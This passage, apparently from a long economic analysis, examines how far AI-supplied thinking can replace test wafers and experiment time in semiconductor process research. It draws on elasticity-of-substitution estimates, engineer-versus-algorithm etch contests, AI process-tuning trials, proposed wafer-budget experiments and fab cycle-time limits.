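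Forecasts of long-run growth depend on whether research input is measured by fab capacity or by the number of experiments, E. Suppose research fabs expand by 5 percent a year, but each relevant experiment takes 3 percent more fab capacity every year. E then grows by only about 2 percent a year. With r = 5, chip quality would eventually grow by about 10 percent a year instead of 25. A forecaster who counts experiments also has to re-estimate r. If experiments have been getting more expensive, research input grew more slowly than spending in the past, so each increase in input produced more progress. The higher r would offset part of the difference.

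### Computer vision research

Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier estimated σ for AI research from the results of research projects instead of prices. Their data cover 151 AI models that classified images or found objects in them, from papers published between 2012 and 2021. For each model, they measured how much it improved on the standard of its time, how much compute went into training it, and how skilled its research team was. To measure skill, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' records.

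The first estimate assumed a Cobb-Douglas production function. In the combined data, 1 percent more compute was associated with about 0.15 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human skill with about 0.28 percent. These figures imply that a company should spend roughly a third of its research budget on compute, compared with equipment shares of 3 to 20 percent in American academic science and engineering.

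They then tested the assumption by adding a term to the equation:

½·ρ·γ·β·(ln S − ln C)²

In this formula only, S is human skill, C is compute, and γ and β are the responses of progress to each (0.28 and 0.15). The term measures how much a lopsided mix of skill and compute lowers or raises progress. Under Cobb-Douglas, ρ is zero and the term disappears. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the equation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, and the estimates of σ clustered tightly around one. For image classification, where they had the most data, σ was slightly above one.

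The method makes this weaker support for Cobb-Douglas than the tight clustering suggests. The added term is an approximation, accurate only when σ is near one. Human skill has no natural unit, and the equation doesn't measure skill and compute relative to a common starting point, so the estimate of σ may depend on the units chosen. Gechert and colleagues found that capital-labor studies that normalize their inputs in this way report values of σ about 0.3 lower, on average, than those that don't.

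The data also include only the compute used to train the published model, not the compute used in the failed experiments that preceded it. A bigger training run can improve a model's accuracy without any new idea. The equivalent for chips would be measuring research input by the size of the finished chip, without counting the test wafers.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Whitfill and Wu planned to run randomized trials to measure σ directly. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still described the existing estimates as inconclusive and listed no experimental result. They considered it unclear whether AI researchers need more experimental compute as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on this point.

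In their view, the ideal data would come from AI companies that gave research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, then compared the teams' progress. That would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor would cost less, and surveying research managers would cost even less.

The earlier calculations showed that doubling cognitive labor has almost the same effect with a ceiling as without one, so a useful experiment needs a far more lopsided mix of labor and compute. AI also helps here, because a team can be given a hundred times as much AI labor much more easily than a hundred times as many colleagues. The experimenters could also cut compute. With s = 0.6, a team that kept all its researchers but had only a hundredth of its usual compute would do about 16 percent of its usual research under Cobb-Douglas, and about 6 percent at ρ = −0.4. That difference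 might be large enough to detect even though progress is hard to measure.

Such a trial would probably use small models, because few organizations can afford many experiments on models as large as the leading ones. Even if it showed a high σ for small-scale research, the findings might not hold for large models. A chip company could run a similar trial by giving process development teams different wafer budgets, but if the teams worked only on single steps, the findings might not hold for the full process.

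### A range for chip research

| Source | Inputs compared | Estimate of σ | Main difference from chip research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval | Capital and labor in US manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 | Plants produce goods, not knowledge |
| Gechert and colleagues | Capital and labor in 121 studies | 0.5 after correction for publication bias; 0.3 with preferred methods | Mostly about producing goods |
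| Growiec and colleagues | Research capital and research labor in the US | 0.7 to 0.8 | Averages over all fields |
| Whitfill and Wu, counting computation | Research compute and labor at AI companies | 2.58 | Ignores the rising cost of a relevant experiment |
| Whitfill and Wu, counting experiments | Near-frontier experiments and labor at AI companies | −0.10 | Cost per experiment rises much faster than for chips |
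| Besiroglu and colleagues | Training compute and skill in computer vision | About 1 | Compute partly measures the size of the product |

None of these numbers is an estimate for chip research, but they make some values of σ more plausible than others. A σ of 2.58 would mean that chip research could continue without any wafers. That seems implausible, and the estimate depends too much on how compute prices are calculated to outweigh this objection. A σ of zero would mean that better analysis never saves a wafer, which is hard to reconcile with how engineers already use simulations to decide what to test. The estimate near zero also comes from data in which the number of experiments could not change.

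A reasonable range for the elasticity of substitution in chip research runs from about 0.3, the preferred estimate for capital and labor, to about 1, the estimate for computer vision. The estimate for research across the whole US economy falls in the upper half of this range, and it comes from the setting most similar to chip research. The range is a judgment, and only data from the semiconductor industry could narrow it with much confidence.

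The range allows very different forecasts. With s = 0.6, research input could have a ceiling as low as 1.5 times today's level or no ceiling at all. The range also includes the crossover at about 0.72, below which a fixed supply of experiments would stop the chip feedback loop from accelerating before chips had improved a hundredfold.

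## What semiconductor evidence says about substitutability

None of the studies of chip research described below estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and experiments. The industry-wide data on research spending combine the two inputs into one number. Studies of individual projects show people needing fewer experiments because they planned them better, or saving labor by running more tests, but the studies leave out the prices or quantities needed to calculate σ. The project evidence is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero for a single manufacturing step, but it doesn't show whether the savings would continue if cognitive labor became a hundred times as abundant.

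### How prices and spending could reveal σ

In principle, chip companies' own accounts contain the answer. Suppose a company pays w for a unit of cognitive labor and p for a unit of experiments, and gets its research done at the lowest cost. If experiments become 1 percent more expensive relative to researchers, the company uses about σ percent fewer of them per researcher. It pays 1 percent more for each one, so the ratio of its spending on experiments to its spending on thinking changes by about 1−σ percent. For changes of any size,

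pE/(wC) = constant × (p/w)^(1−σ)

If experiments' share of spending rises when their relative price rises, σ is below one. If the share stays the same, σ is one, and if it falls, σ is above one. The table shows how a doubling of that relative price would affect a company that spends 40 percent of its research budget on experiments. The figures in the table and in this section's other worked examples are original calculations.

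| σ | Experiments' share of spending after the price doubles | Ceiling on research input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 52 percent | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 49 percent | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 45 percent | 8.5 |
| 1 | 40 percent | none |
| 1.5 | 32 percent | none |

An economist would have to measure the share to within a few percentage points to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 0.7, even though a σ of 0.7 implies a ceiling more than three times as high.

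As in the factory studies, technology changes along with prices, so even perfect spending data could give the wrong σ. Economists call technical change biased when it makes one input more productive relative to the other. Suppose the relative price of experiments doubles and their share of spending rises from 40 to 49 percent, which suggests a σ of 0.5. If better software also doubled what each engineer could do during those years, the company would in effect be paying half as much for the same engineering work, and experiments would have become four times as expensive relative to thinking. The same rise in share would then imply a σ of 0.75, and the ceiling would be about 16 instead of 2.5.

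The price of an experiment is also hard to define, because engineers may learn more from a test wafer for the newest process than from an older, cheaper one. If the price per wafer triples relative to pay and the spending ratio rises by 20 percent, σ appears to be 0.83. If each wafer also yields twice as much information, the price of information has risen only 1.5-fold and σ is 0.55. An economist therefore needs to adjust the wafer price for quality, which requires a judgment about what counts as quality.

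The accounts may mix research with production, since engineers often run test wafers on tools that also make chips for sale. A company might spend 60 million dollars on thinking and 40 million on experiments, but record half the cost of the experiments under production. Its research accounts would then show a cognitive share of 75 percent instead of 60. If it always records half the cost there, the error cancels out of the estimate of σ, which depends only on changes in the ratio of experimental to cognitive spending. But the false share still raises the ceiling from 9.9 to 32 at ρ = −0.4. If the company later moves some of these costs back to research, the ratio rises with no change in prices, and the estimate of σ is wrong too.

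Tool time may not have a meaningful price, though the formula assumes that managers can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. When an engineer waits for a slot on an etch tool, the accounts don't record the cost of the delay, and the company can't remove the delay by paying the listed hourly rate for more slots.

Wang and colleagues judge that physical experiments and large simulation runs dominate the budgets of the most advanced processes. This doesn't reveal σ either, because it groups experiments with simulation, which counts as cognitive labor here, and because a high share in one year gives no information about σ without earlier shares and prices.

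### Industry data on research spending

The best-known measurement of chip research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers is calculated from spending rather than by counting people. Bloom and colleagues describe the method in their 2017 working paper. They added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment manufacturers, then divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of researchers the companies could have hired at that wage if they had spent all the money on hiring.

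Estimates of the growth in research effort depend on which spending counts as chip research. The narrow version of the measure weights each company's R&D by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, because large companies do many kinds of research. For Intel, that share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. The broad version counts all the R&D of specialized chip companies and applies patent weights only to conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. Depending on the version, research effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold from 1971 to 2014, with a baseline estimate of 18-fold.

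These data give an estimate of the returns parameter r. Bloom and colleagues assume that transistors per chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year, the rate implied by a doubling every two years. In the baseline, research effort grew by about 6.8 percent a year. When progress is steady, r is the ratio of the two growth rates, so it is about 5.1, close to the value of 5 that growth models use. The 8-fold figure gives 7.3 and the 26-fold figure gives 4.6. All three estimates are based on transistor counts, and an estimate for performance per dollar could differ.

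The same data can't be used to estimate σ, because Bloom and colleagues divide total spending by a wage, which counts spending on experiments as additional researchers. Suppose a company has 60 researchers and spends as much on experiments as it would on 40 more. Their measure is 100. If experiments become twice as expensive relative to pay, and the company keeps the same staff and runs the same number of experiments, the measure rises to 140. It would also rise to 140 if prices stayed the same and the company hired 40 more researchers. Part of the measured decline in research productivity could therefore come from a rising price of experiments, but nobody can tell how much without separate figures for the two inputs.

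Bloom and colleagues needed only a consistent measure of total research effort, because they were asking whether a constant effort can sustain constant exponential growth. They argue that the wage is the right deflator even when research uses equipment and materials as well as people. The blog Nintil notes that capital spending plausibly makes up a lot of semiconductor R&D, and reports the same result after adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages. Changing the deflator changes the size of the total but doesn't divide it by type of input. To estimate σ for these 41 companies, an economist would need their research budgets divided into pay, wafers and tool time, with a price series for each.

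### Fewer experiments for the same result

Project studies avoid some of these accounting problems by asking how many experiments people need to reach a given goal. The CES function can answer the same question. Hold research input at F = 1 and solve for E:

E = [(1 − s·C^ρ)/(1−s)]^(1/ρ)

With ρ below zero and unlimited cognitive labor, E falls to (1−s)^(−1/ρ), which is one divided by the ceiling. For example, if unlimited cognitive labor could speed up research at most 9.9-fold with today's experiments, keeping research at today's pace would still require at least about a tenth of those experiments. The table shows how E approaches this minimum as cognitive labor increases, for a cognitive share of 0.6.

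| Cognitive labor C | Experiments needed, Cobb-Douglas | Experiments needed, ρ = −0.4 | Experiments needed, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 2 | 35 percent | 46 percent | 57 percent |
| 10 | 3 percent | 20 percent | 43 percent |
| 100 | 0.1 percent | 13 percent | 40 percent |
| unlimited | 0 | 10 percent | 40 percent |

In the last column, almost all the reduction in experiments comes from the first few multiples of cognitive labor. Under Cobb-Douglas, every tenfold increase in cognitive labor cuts the number of experiments needed by the same large factor. A study that compares only two ways of working can't distinguish a one-time reduction from one that continues, since both begin with a large drop.

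Holding the goal fixed is more informative than holding the number of experiments fixed. If the number of experiments stays at today's level, doubling cognitive labor has almost the same effect with or without a ceiling. If the goal is fixed, doubling cognitive labor cuts the number of experiments needed to 35 percent of the original under Cobb-Douglas, which has no ceiling, and to 46 percent at ρ = −0.4, which has one. The gap between the two cases is larger with a fixed goal because researchers use more cognitive labor per wafer as the number of wafers falls.

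### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik and colleagues ran a contest in which players had to develop a plasma process that etches a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, with 11 settings to choose. For each recipe, a simulator returned six measurements of the hole and a picture of its cross-section. Players finished when a recipe met the target on all six measurements. Each recipe cost the player $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch cost another $1,000 for operating the tool. Before the contest, the team tested 35,000 random recipes to check that players were unlikely to succeed by luck, and about 0.003 percent met the target.

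Kanarik's team chose a simulator because variation in real wafers and tools would have made the players' results hard to compare. Running so many attempts on real wafers would also have been very expensive.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part. They usually changed only one or two settings at a time, submitted about four recipes per batch, and relied on what they knew about plasmas. All six progressed quickly at first, then slowed near the target, where improving one measurement tended to worsen another. The three senior engineers, each with more than seven years of experience, spent about half as much as the three juniors to make the same progress. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000.

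The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next recipe by weighing promising settings against unexplored ones. Three versions made 100 attempts each, starting from 32 random recipes and without any knowledge of plasma physics. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the expert. The team stopped the other attempts when they reached the expert's cost, but allowed one to continue, and it met the target at $739,000.

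The best results came when the expert ran the early experiments, narrowed the range for each setting, and then handed the data to an algorithm, which made all the later choices. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost was $52,000. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little data, while a later one meant the expert had already spent money on fine-tuning that the algorithm did better.

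Lam Research, where the team worked, later claimed on presentation slides that the combined approach had cut chip development costs by 50 percent. The contest showed that the approach halved the cost of experiments for one simulated step out of the hundreds in a real process. The dollar figures cover only experiments, because nobody priced the engineers' time or the computing.

That makes the contest more useful as evidence on σ than a study of total costs would be, but the published costs don't show how much cognitive labor the algorithm added. According to the formula, halving the experiments takes about 1.6 times as much cognitive labor under Cobb-Douglas, 1.8 times at ρ = −0.4, and 3 times at ρ = −1. Any of these could fit the published costs.

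The result does set a lower limit on σ. If the algorithm counts as extra cognitive labor, and that labor halved the number of experiments, the ceiling for this task is at least 2. With a cognitive share of 0.6, σ would have to be at least about 0.43. The task's true share is unknown, and a higher share would lower this limit, but a σ of zero doesn't fit the result for any share.

The algorithms failed on their own, which suggests that the kind of thinking matters as well as the amount. By narrowing the range of settings, the expert raised the chance that a random recipe would work from 0.003 to 0.27 percent, a 90-fold increase. To do this, the expert relied on years of earlier experiments, whose cost the contest did not count. An AI system that had learned the same physics might narrow the settings for any number of new processes, so the earlier experiments could reduce the number needed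 for each one.

Kanarik and colleagues doubt that this can go on indefinitely. They argue that the settings interact in such complicated ways close to the target that any model needs new data from exactly that region, leaving a "perpetual need for more data" even with the help of algorithms. If they are right, there is a minimum number of experiments, as the formula implies for σ below one. They base this argument on their understanding of plasma processes. The contest itself showed a one-time saving from adding one kind of algorithm, and no one tested whether a much more capable planner could have reached the target with ten recipes.

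### Cheap and expensive prototypes

In the 1990s, some chip designers could make prototypes far more cheaply than others. *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (Thomke, 1998) compared projects that used electrically programmable logic devices with similar projects that used application-specific chips. A designer can program a logic device at a desk and test it immediately. Prototyping an application-specific chip requires masks and a fab run, so designers simulate more before they commit to a prototype.

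The projects with application-specific chips took 2.2 times as many person-months as those with programmable devices. Thomke attributed over 43 percent of the difference to how the teams experimented. If a project with programmable devices took 10 person-months, a comparable one with application-specific chips would have taken 22, and at least 5 of the 12 extra person-months would have come from how the team experimented.

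In this study, cheap experiments reduced the labor that design work needed. AI would instead make labor cheap, which might reduce the number of experiments needed. The finding is still relevant to AI because σ governs both kinds of substitution in the CES function. It shows that people can do the same design work with less thinking and more testing, but this is possible at any σ above zero. Estimating σ would also require the number of prototypes in each project and their cost. The study compares two technologies, so it too shows a one-time change.

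Its account of simulation suggests why returns to thinking decline. *GET IT WRONG THE FIRST TIME, SAYS HARVARD PROFESSOR* (1998), a press release from INFORMS, which published the study, explains that designers do best to begin with simulation, when a design still contains many errors that a computer can find cheaply. As they fix these, each further hour of simulation finds fewer errors, until a real prototype becomes the cheaper way to find the next one. A designer with free simulation would switch later than one who pays for it, but would still need the prototype to find errors that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

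Thomke also found that designers often switched at the wrong time. Some stopped simulating because the time allotted for it had run out, and rivalry between simulation and prototype teams also interfered. This weakens any estimate of σ from spending and prices, because such estimates assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of simulation and prototyping. If schedules and rivalries determine the mix, spending may hardly respond to a change in prices. An economist who assumed cost minimization would then conclude that the two inputs are poor substitutes, even if engineers could easily have replaced one with the other.

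### Experience and experimentation

Two Harvard Business School studies examined semiconductor R&D organizations. Iansiti (2000), in *How the Incumbent Can Win*, used data on development projects to study how companies manage technological transitions by generating knowledge through experiments and accumulating it in experienced people. West and Iansiti (2003), in *Experience, experimentation, and the accumulation of knowledge*, found that both experimentation and experience were significantly correlated with performance, while other measures of R&D commitment and organization were not. They concluded that the two "can function as at least partial substitutes for one another".

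West and Iansiti use "substitutes" in its everyday sense, so their finding doesn't rule out that cognitive labor and experiments are complements in the economic sense. Even at ρ = −1, where the two are complements, doubling cognitive labor cuts the experiments needed by 43 percent. Partial substitution is therefore compatible with a low ceiling on the speedup from cognitive labor, a high ceiling or none.

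Engineers gain experience by running experiments, so a company can't acquire this kind of cognitive input independently of its past wafers, the way it can hire theorists. The correlation could also have other causes. For example, well-managed companies might both keep their engineers longer and run better experiments.

West and Iansiti also describe how Intel moved over the years toward more experimentation as a way of gaining knowledge. This is one company's shift, and the shift that matters for AI is in the opposite direction, away from experimentation. Neither study covers a company whose expertise grew many times over while its laboratory stayed the same size, because no company has been in that position.

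### Recent trials of AI

The etch contest used a simulator, so it left open whether algorithms can cope with real wafers. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, tested an algorithm on an industrial machine that cuts finished wafers into individual chips with a laser. Several team members worked at ASMPT, an equipment company. Developing the cutting process for a new type of wafer normally takes two to four weeks of expert work and a lot of expensive wafer material, because the cut has to be fast and clean without weakening the chips. No accurate simulator of the process exists.

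The algorithm chose 11 settings for three passes of the laser. A technician ran each trial cut and fed the measurements back. The algorithm searched first with quick optical measurements and used the most expensive test, in which a machine bends chips until they break, only on promising candidates. On production wafers, the resulting processes made chips as strong as those from an expert's process and ran 34 percent faster. Production became faster still when an expert refined one of the algorithm's results.

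The 34 percent refers to the speed of the finished process, not the speed of the research. The trial shows mainly that AI can supply the cognitive labor. A technician and an algorithm did a job that used to need an expert, but they still had to cut wafers after every decision. Ordering the tests better did save some experiments, because cheap optical tests replaced some of the expensive strength tests. A planner can make that improvement only once, so any further savings would have to come from choosing better candidates.

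*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* is a rare study of how knowledge from one series of experiments affects the next. An algorithm first optimized four settings, including temperature and gas flows, for growing thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. The researchers extracted a simple strategy from the results, and a human experimenter then followed it without any algorithm, adjusting one setting at a time. After 58 runs, the experimenter's films were nearly as good as the algorithm's best.

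The strategy can be reused in later projects without further work, so it stays useful for longer than a single good recipe. But the experimenter still needed 58 runs to repeat a result that someone had already achieved on the same material within the same limits. If the rule had let the experimenter predict the best settings, a few runs would have been enough. This suggests that a compact rule can guide the search without removing most of the experiments. It does not show how many experiments a planner with a far more detailed model could have eliminated.

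Gu, Ying and colleagues, one of whom worked at Lam Research, report much larger savings in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025). Their method also searches for plasma etching recipes. It begins with an emulator, a neural network trained on earlier pairs of recipes and results. A second, very small network then learns to work backward from a desired result to a recipe by training on the emulator, which takes almost no resources to run. Finally, the method corrects the remaining errors on the machine itself. This stage took five iterations, which Gu and colleagues describe as significantly better than both Bayesian optimization and human experts.

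The five iterations can't be read as five wafers, because the count leaves out all the earlier data that the emulator needed, and the method can run on a trained model of a machine as well as on actual hardware. If many new targets can share one emulator and the data behind it, the saving per target could be large. When the process changes enough to make the emulator wrong, the company has to collect data again. Training the second network on the emulator is the part that more computing could extend without using wafers. Past a certain point, however, more training only makes that network better at reproducing the emulator's mistakes, which can only be corrected using the machine.

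Language models are another kind of planner. They start with some general knowledge of chemistry and can explain their choices. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models on ALD process* (2026) examines how well they tune atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. The models must choose how long each of two gases flows so that every layer is complete and the process takes as little time as possible. They propose experiments and receive results from a simulated reactor, and the researchers check whether the proposals are consistent with the models' stated reasoning. A setup like this could provide what the other trials lack, because an experimenter can let a language model think ten or a hundred times as long before each experiment. A simulated reactor can't show how the models would handle the quirks of a real one.

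Each of these trials concerns a single process step whose result is measurable soon afterward. Better planning probably saves the most experiments under those conditions. When a fault appears only after hundreds of further steps, engineers learn less from each wafer and may not know which step to change, so σ could be lower for a complete manufacturing process.

### A test with wafer budgets

A chip company or toolmaker could estimate σ with an experiment. It would choose process problems that experienced engineers consider about equally hard, such as etch steps with different target shapes, and randomly assign each problem either an ordinary amount of AI effort or ten times as much. It would then count the wafers each team used to meet its target. Assuming a cognitive share of 0.6, if the teams with ordinary AI effort needed 100 wafers on average, the teams with ten times as much should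 need about 43 if ρ is −1, 20 if it is −0.4, and only 3 under Cobb-Douglas.

Even if the company matched the problems carefully, they would differ in difficulty. If the number of wafers typically varied by a factor of two in either direction, about 14 problems in each group would be enough to distinguish an average of 20 wafers from an average of 43 in roughly four trials out of five. At $1,000 per experiment, the wafers would cost about $2 million.

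The company should also give some teams a fixed wafer budget and measure their progress when it runs out. Under Cobb-Douglas, ten times as much cognitive labor multiplies research input by 4.0 regardless of the budget. At ρ = −0.4, it multiplies research input by 3.1 with the usual number of wafers but by only 2.3 with a quarter as many. If AI helps less where wafers are scarcer, σ is below one. The company can make this comparison without knowing its cognitive share, but it needs a measure of progress that means the same thing in every group.

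Cognitive labor would be the hardest quantity to measure. Ten times as much computing may not produce ten times as much useful thinking, and if the extra computing achieved nothing, the wafers would appear irreplaceable. A control group could work on simulated versions of the problems with unlimited experiments. Since experiments would not limit this group, any gain from the extra computing would show how much useful thinking it adds. The company could then use that figure for C in the groups with real wafers.

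The trial should also include some problems that span several steps, with a measurement only at the end, and it should be repeated as AI systems improve. One round could show how many wafers today's AI saves, but only a series would show whether the minimum number needed keeps falling.

A cheaper alternative is to vary the price of experiments. Many engineers get their wafers and tool time from a shared laboratory inside the company. Management could charge each team's budget for both, double the charge for a randomly chosen half of the teams, and let every team spend the rest on AI or staff as it liked. All the teams would have the same technology, wafers and bookkeeping, so a difference in the share spent on experiments, valued at each team's own charges, could come only from the price. If the share started at 40 percent, a rise to about 49 percent would indicate a σ of 0.5, and no change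 would indicate a σ of one. The result would apply only to the short run, because teams would have just a few months to develop methods that use fewer wafers.

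## Waiting for wafers: limits set by elapsed time

The CES function includes the number of experiments but not their order. In the formula, a hundred test wafers add the same research input whether a fab runs them all at once or one at a time, with engineers studying each result before planning the next run. In practice, many experiments have to run in sequence because each result determines what to try next. Each experiment takes time, and a fab can't finish one wafer sooner by running another beside it. This limits the speed of research at any σ, even where the quantity of wafers imposes no ceiling.

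### One learning cycle

To test a change to a new manufacturing process on complete chips, engineers first need new masks if the change alters the circuit pattern. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* cites a survey of mask makers in which it took about 7 to 13 days to produce and ship a mask, depending on the process. Drawing the pattern with an electron beam took about 30 hours on traditional machines and takes about 10 on newer ones with many beams. Engineers who change only a recipe can reuse their old masks.

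The wafer then travels through the fab in a lot, typically of 25, and goes through 600 to 1,000 steps or more. Fabs measure speed in days per mask layer, where a layer is one printed pattern plus its deposition, etching and cleaning. Before extreme ultraviolet lithography reached production, Semiconductor Engineering reported an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer and a best of 0.8. A 28-nanometer process, with 40 to 50 layers, took about 40 days, and the newer 7-nanometer process, with 80 to 85 layers, was estimated to take 80 to 85 days. An ASML manager expected extreme ultraviolet machines to save at least a month at 7 nanometers because they need fewer exposures. Even so, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for the 2-nanometer generation.

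During fabrication, engineers measure film thicknesses and line widths and look for defects. These checks can reveal a bad step within hours or days, but engineers can't measure how a finished circuit behaves until fabrication ends. They then touch fine needles to test structures on the wafer to measure leakage, resistance and the voltage at which transistors switch on. If something is wrong, they may cut through a device and examine it under an electron microscope before deciding what to change.

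Engineers can avoid much of the wait with a short run, which takes a wafer through only the steps in question. At 1 to 1.5 days per layer, a run of three layers takes 3 to 4.5 days instead of several months. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometer chips, started the first lot of wafers in its new fab on June 16, 2025 and had measurements of working transistors by July 10, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025). Those dates are 24 days apart, although the same article gives the time as 12 days. The wafers carried test structures rather than complete chips. A short run can't reveal faults that arise when later steps heat, etch or contaminate the layers already built, so engineers still need to take some wafers through the whole process.

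### Tests that need a fixed time

Reliability testing is harder to shorten. A chip should work for years, so engineers stress samples with heat and raised voltage to make them age faster. A common qualification test lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. For many failures, the gain from heat follows the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = exp[(Eₐ/k)·(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Eₐ, the activation energy, describes how strongly heat speeds up the failure. With a typical Eₐ of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C, so 1,000 hours represent almost nine years of use. At 150°C, the same aging would take 300 hours. But more heat can also cause failures that would never occur in normal use, and then the test no longer predicts how long the chip will last.

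Testing more chips shortens the test only for some kinds of failure. If chips fail at random at a constant rate, engineers can test twice as many for half as long. If they wear out, as when a metal wire slowly thins until it breaks, testing a thousand chips for one hour reveals almost nothing about the thousandth hour. AI could predict wear from early measurements, but someone has to check those predictions against chips that have aged for the full period. Companies can often run these tests while other development continues, so the six-week test delays a project only when everything else is ready, or when chips fail and the test has to start again.

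### The formula for the limit

Let t be the fraction of a project's elapsed time during which physical work waits for thinking. If AI makes that thinking instantaneous and nothing else changes, only the fraction 1−t remains:

largest speedup = 1/(1−t)

However fast AI makes the thinking, the project runs at most 1.7 times as fast with t = 0.4 and at most 5 times as fast with t = 0.8. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold speedup in thinking. If AI makes the thinking only ten times as fast, a project with t = 0.4 runs 1.56 times as fast.

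This is Amdahl's law, as was the ceiling for σ = 0.5, but t is a share of time and s is a share of money. The two can differ widely because many people work at once and keep working while wafers are in the fab. For example, a process development group might spend 60 percent of its budget on thinking, so s = 0.6. In each cycle, its wafers spend 90 days in the fab and in testing, and the next cycle can't start until the engineers have spent another 30 days on analysis and a new plan. The engineers are paid for all 120 days, since they study earlier lots and run simulations during the first 90. All of that pay counts toward s, but only the last 30 days count toward t. That makes t = 30/120 = 0.25, so instantaneous thinking would speed up the project by only a third.

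For a single etch step, t can be larger than s. Kanarik and colleagues priced a batch of four recipes at $5,000. If an engineer who costs $800 a day thinks for four days before each batch, and running and measuring the batch takes one day, t is 0.8 but s is only about 0.4. In chip design, a project that spends nine months on design and then four on manufacturing has a t of about 0.7, so it could go at most 3.3 times as fast.

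The limit applies to a single chain of dependent work. A company with free cognitive labor and enough wafers could run ten projects at once and finish ten times as many in a year. But each project would still take at least the time given by the formula, and a project that builds on another's results would still have to wait for them.

### Twelve cycles or six

The formula also assumes that the number of cycles stays the same. Suppose a new process takes twelve consecutive learning cycles, each with 60 days of thinking and 90 days of physical work (80 in the fab and 10 of testing). The project takes 1,800 days, or almost five years. With instantaneous thinking, it takes 1,080 days, which corresponds to the 1.7-fold speedup for t = 0.4.

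If better planning also gets the process working in six cycles, each cycle still needs 90 days of physical work, but the project takes 540 days and runs 3.3 times as fast as the original. In general, cutting the number of cycles from n₀ to n₁ multiplies the limit by n₀/n₁. This is the best reply to the elapsed-time argument, because the limit of 1.7 assumes that researchers think faster but plan no better. How far n₁ can fall depends partly on the methods AI uses to choose experiments and on how many variants a fab can run side by side.

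Engineers can test variants in parallel instead of sequentially, but the number of variants rises quickly if the choices interact. For example, if each of the twelve cycles settles one design decision with three options, and the best option depends on the earlier decisions, engineers have to test three variants per cycle. Settling two decisions in one cycle requires testing all nine combinations, and settling three requires testing all 27.

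| Decisions per cycle | Cycles | Variants in total | Physical time, at 90 days per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 36 | 1,080 days |
| 2 | 6 | 54 | 540 days |
| 3 | 4 | 108 | 360 days |
| 4 | 3 | 243 | 270 days |
| 6 | 2 | 1,458 | 180 days |
| 12 | 1 | 531,441 | 90 days |

In this example, halving the number of cycles takes only 50 percent more variants, and nine variants fit in one lot of 25 wafers. A single cycle would take half a million variants. If simulation first rules out one option for every decision, two cycles need 128 variants instead of 1,458. If the decisions don't interact, engineers can test all of them together at little extra cost. Time, wafers and thought can therefore partly replace one another, and a company with more wafers can finish sooner as well as get more results.

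The example makes parallel testing look more useful than it is, because the engineers know all twelve decisions in advance. Intel's engineers learned that they needed a metal gate only after they had built slow transistors. A planner can't easily include variants that solve a problem nobody has seen yet, though a very capable planner might have tested metal gates alongside the first insulators, which would have removed at least one round.

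Companies already overlap their experiments by starting new lots before earlier ones finish, although they must then plan the new lots without the earlier results. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) gives a partial record of how TSMC developed its 2-nanometer process. On a test chip of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, the share of working chips was over 50 percent in April 2023, over 80 percent a year later and over 90 percent in May 2025. At the typical 120 days per pass, only about six complete passes would fit one after another in those 25 months. TSMC's development wafers probably moved faster than that, but the company still seems to have either learned a lot from each pass or depended heavily on short runs and overlapping lots.

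### Queues and physics

Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting for a machine. jms_embedded, a user of the SemiWiki forum, collected published figures of one to two days per layer and found that this is usually three to five times the raw processing time. That implies about 5 to 16 hours of processing per layer.

Fabs accept this waiting because their machines are expensive and idle machines earn nothing. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random processing times,

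average wait = ρ_u/(1−ρ_u) × average processing time

where ρ_u is utilization, the fraction of the time that a machine is busy (and has nothing to do with the substitution parameter). At 80 percent utilization a lot waits four times as long as its processing takes, and at 90 percent nine times. At 50 percent, the wait and the processing are equally long. A research fab that went from 80 to 50 percent would cut the total time per step by 60 percent, but it would need 1.6 times as many machines to run the same number of wafers. EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, accordingly describes fab times as longer than they could be, but "about as long as it should be".

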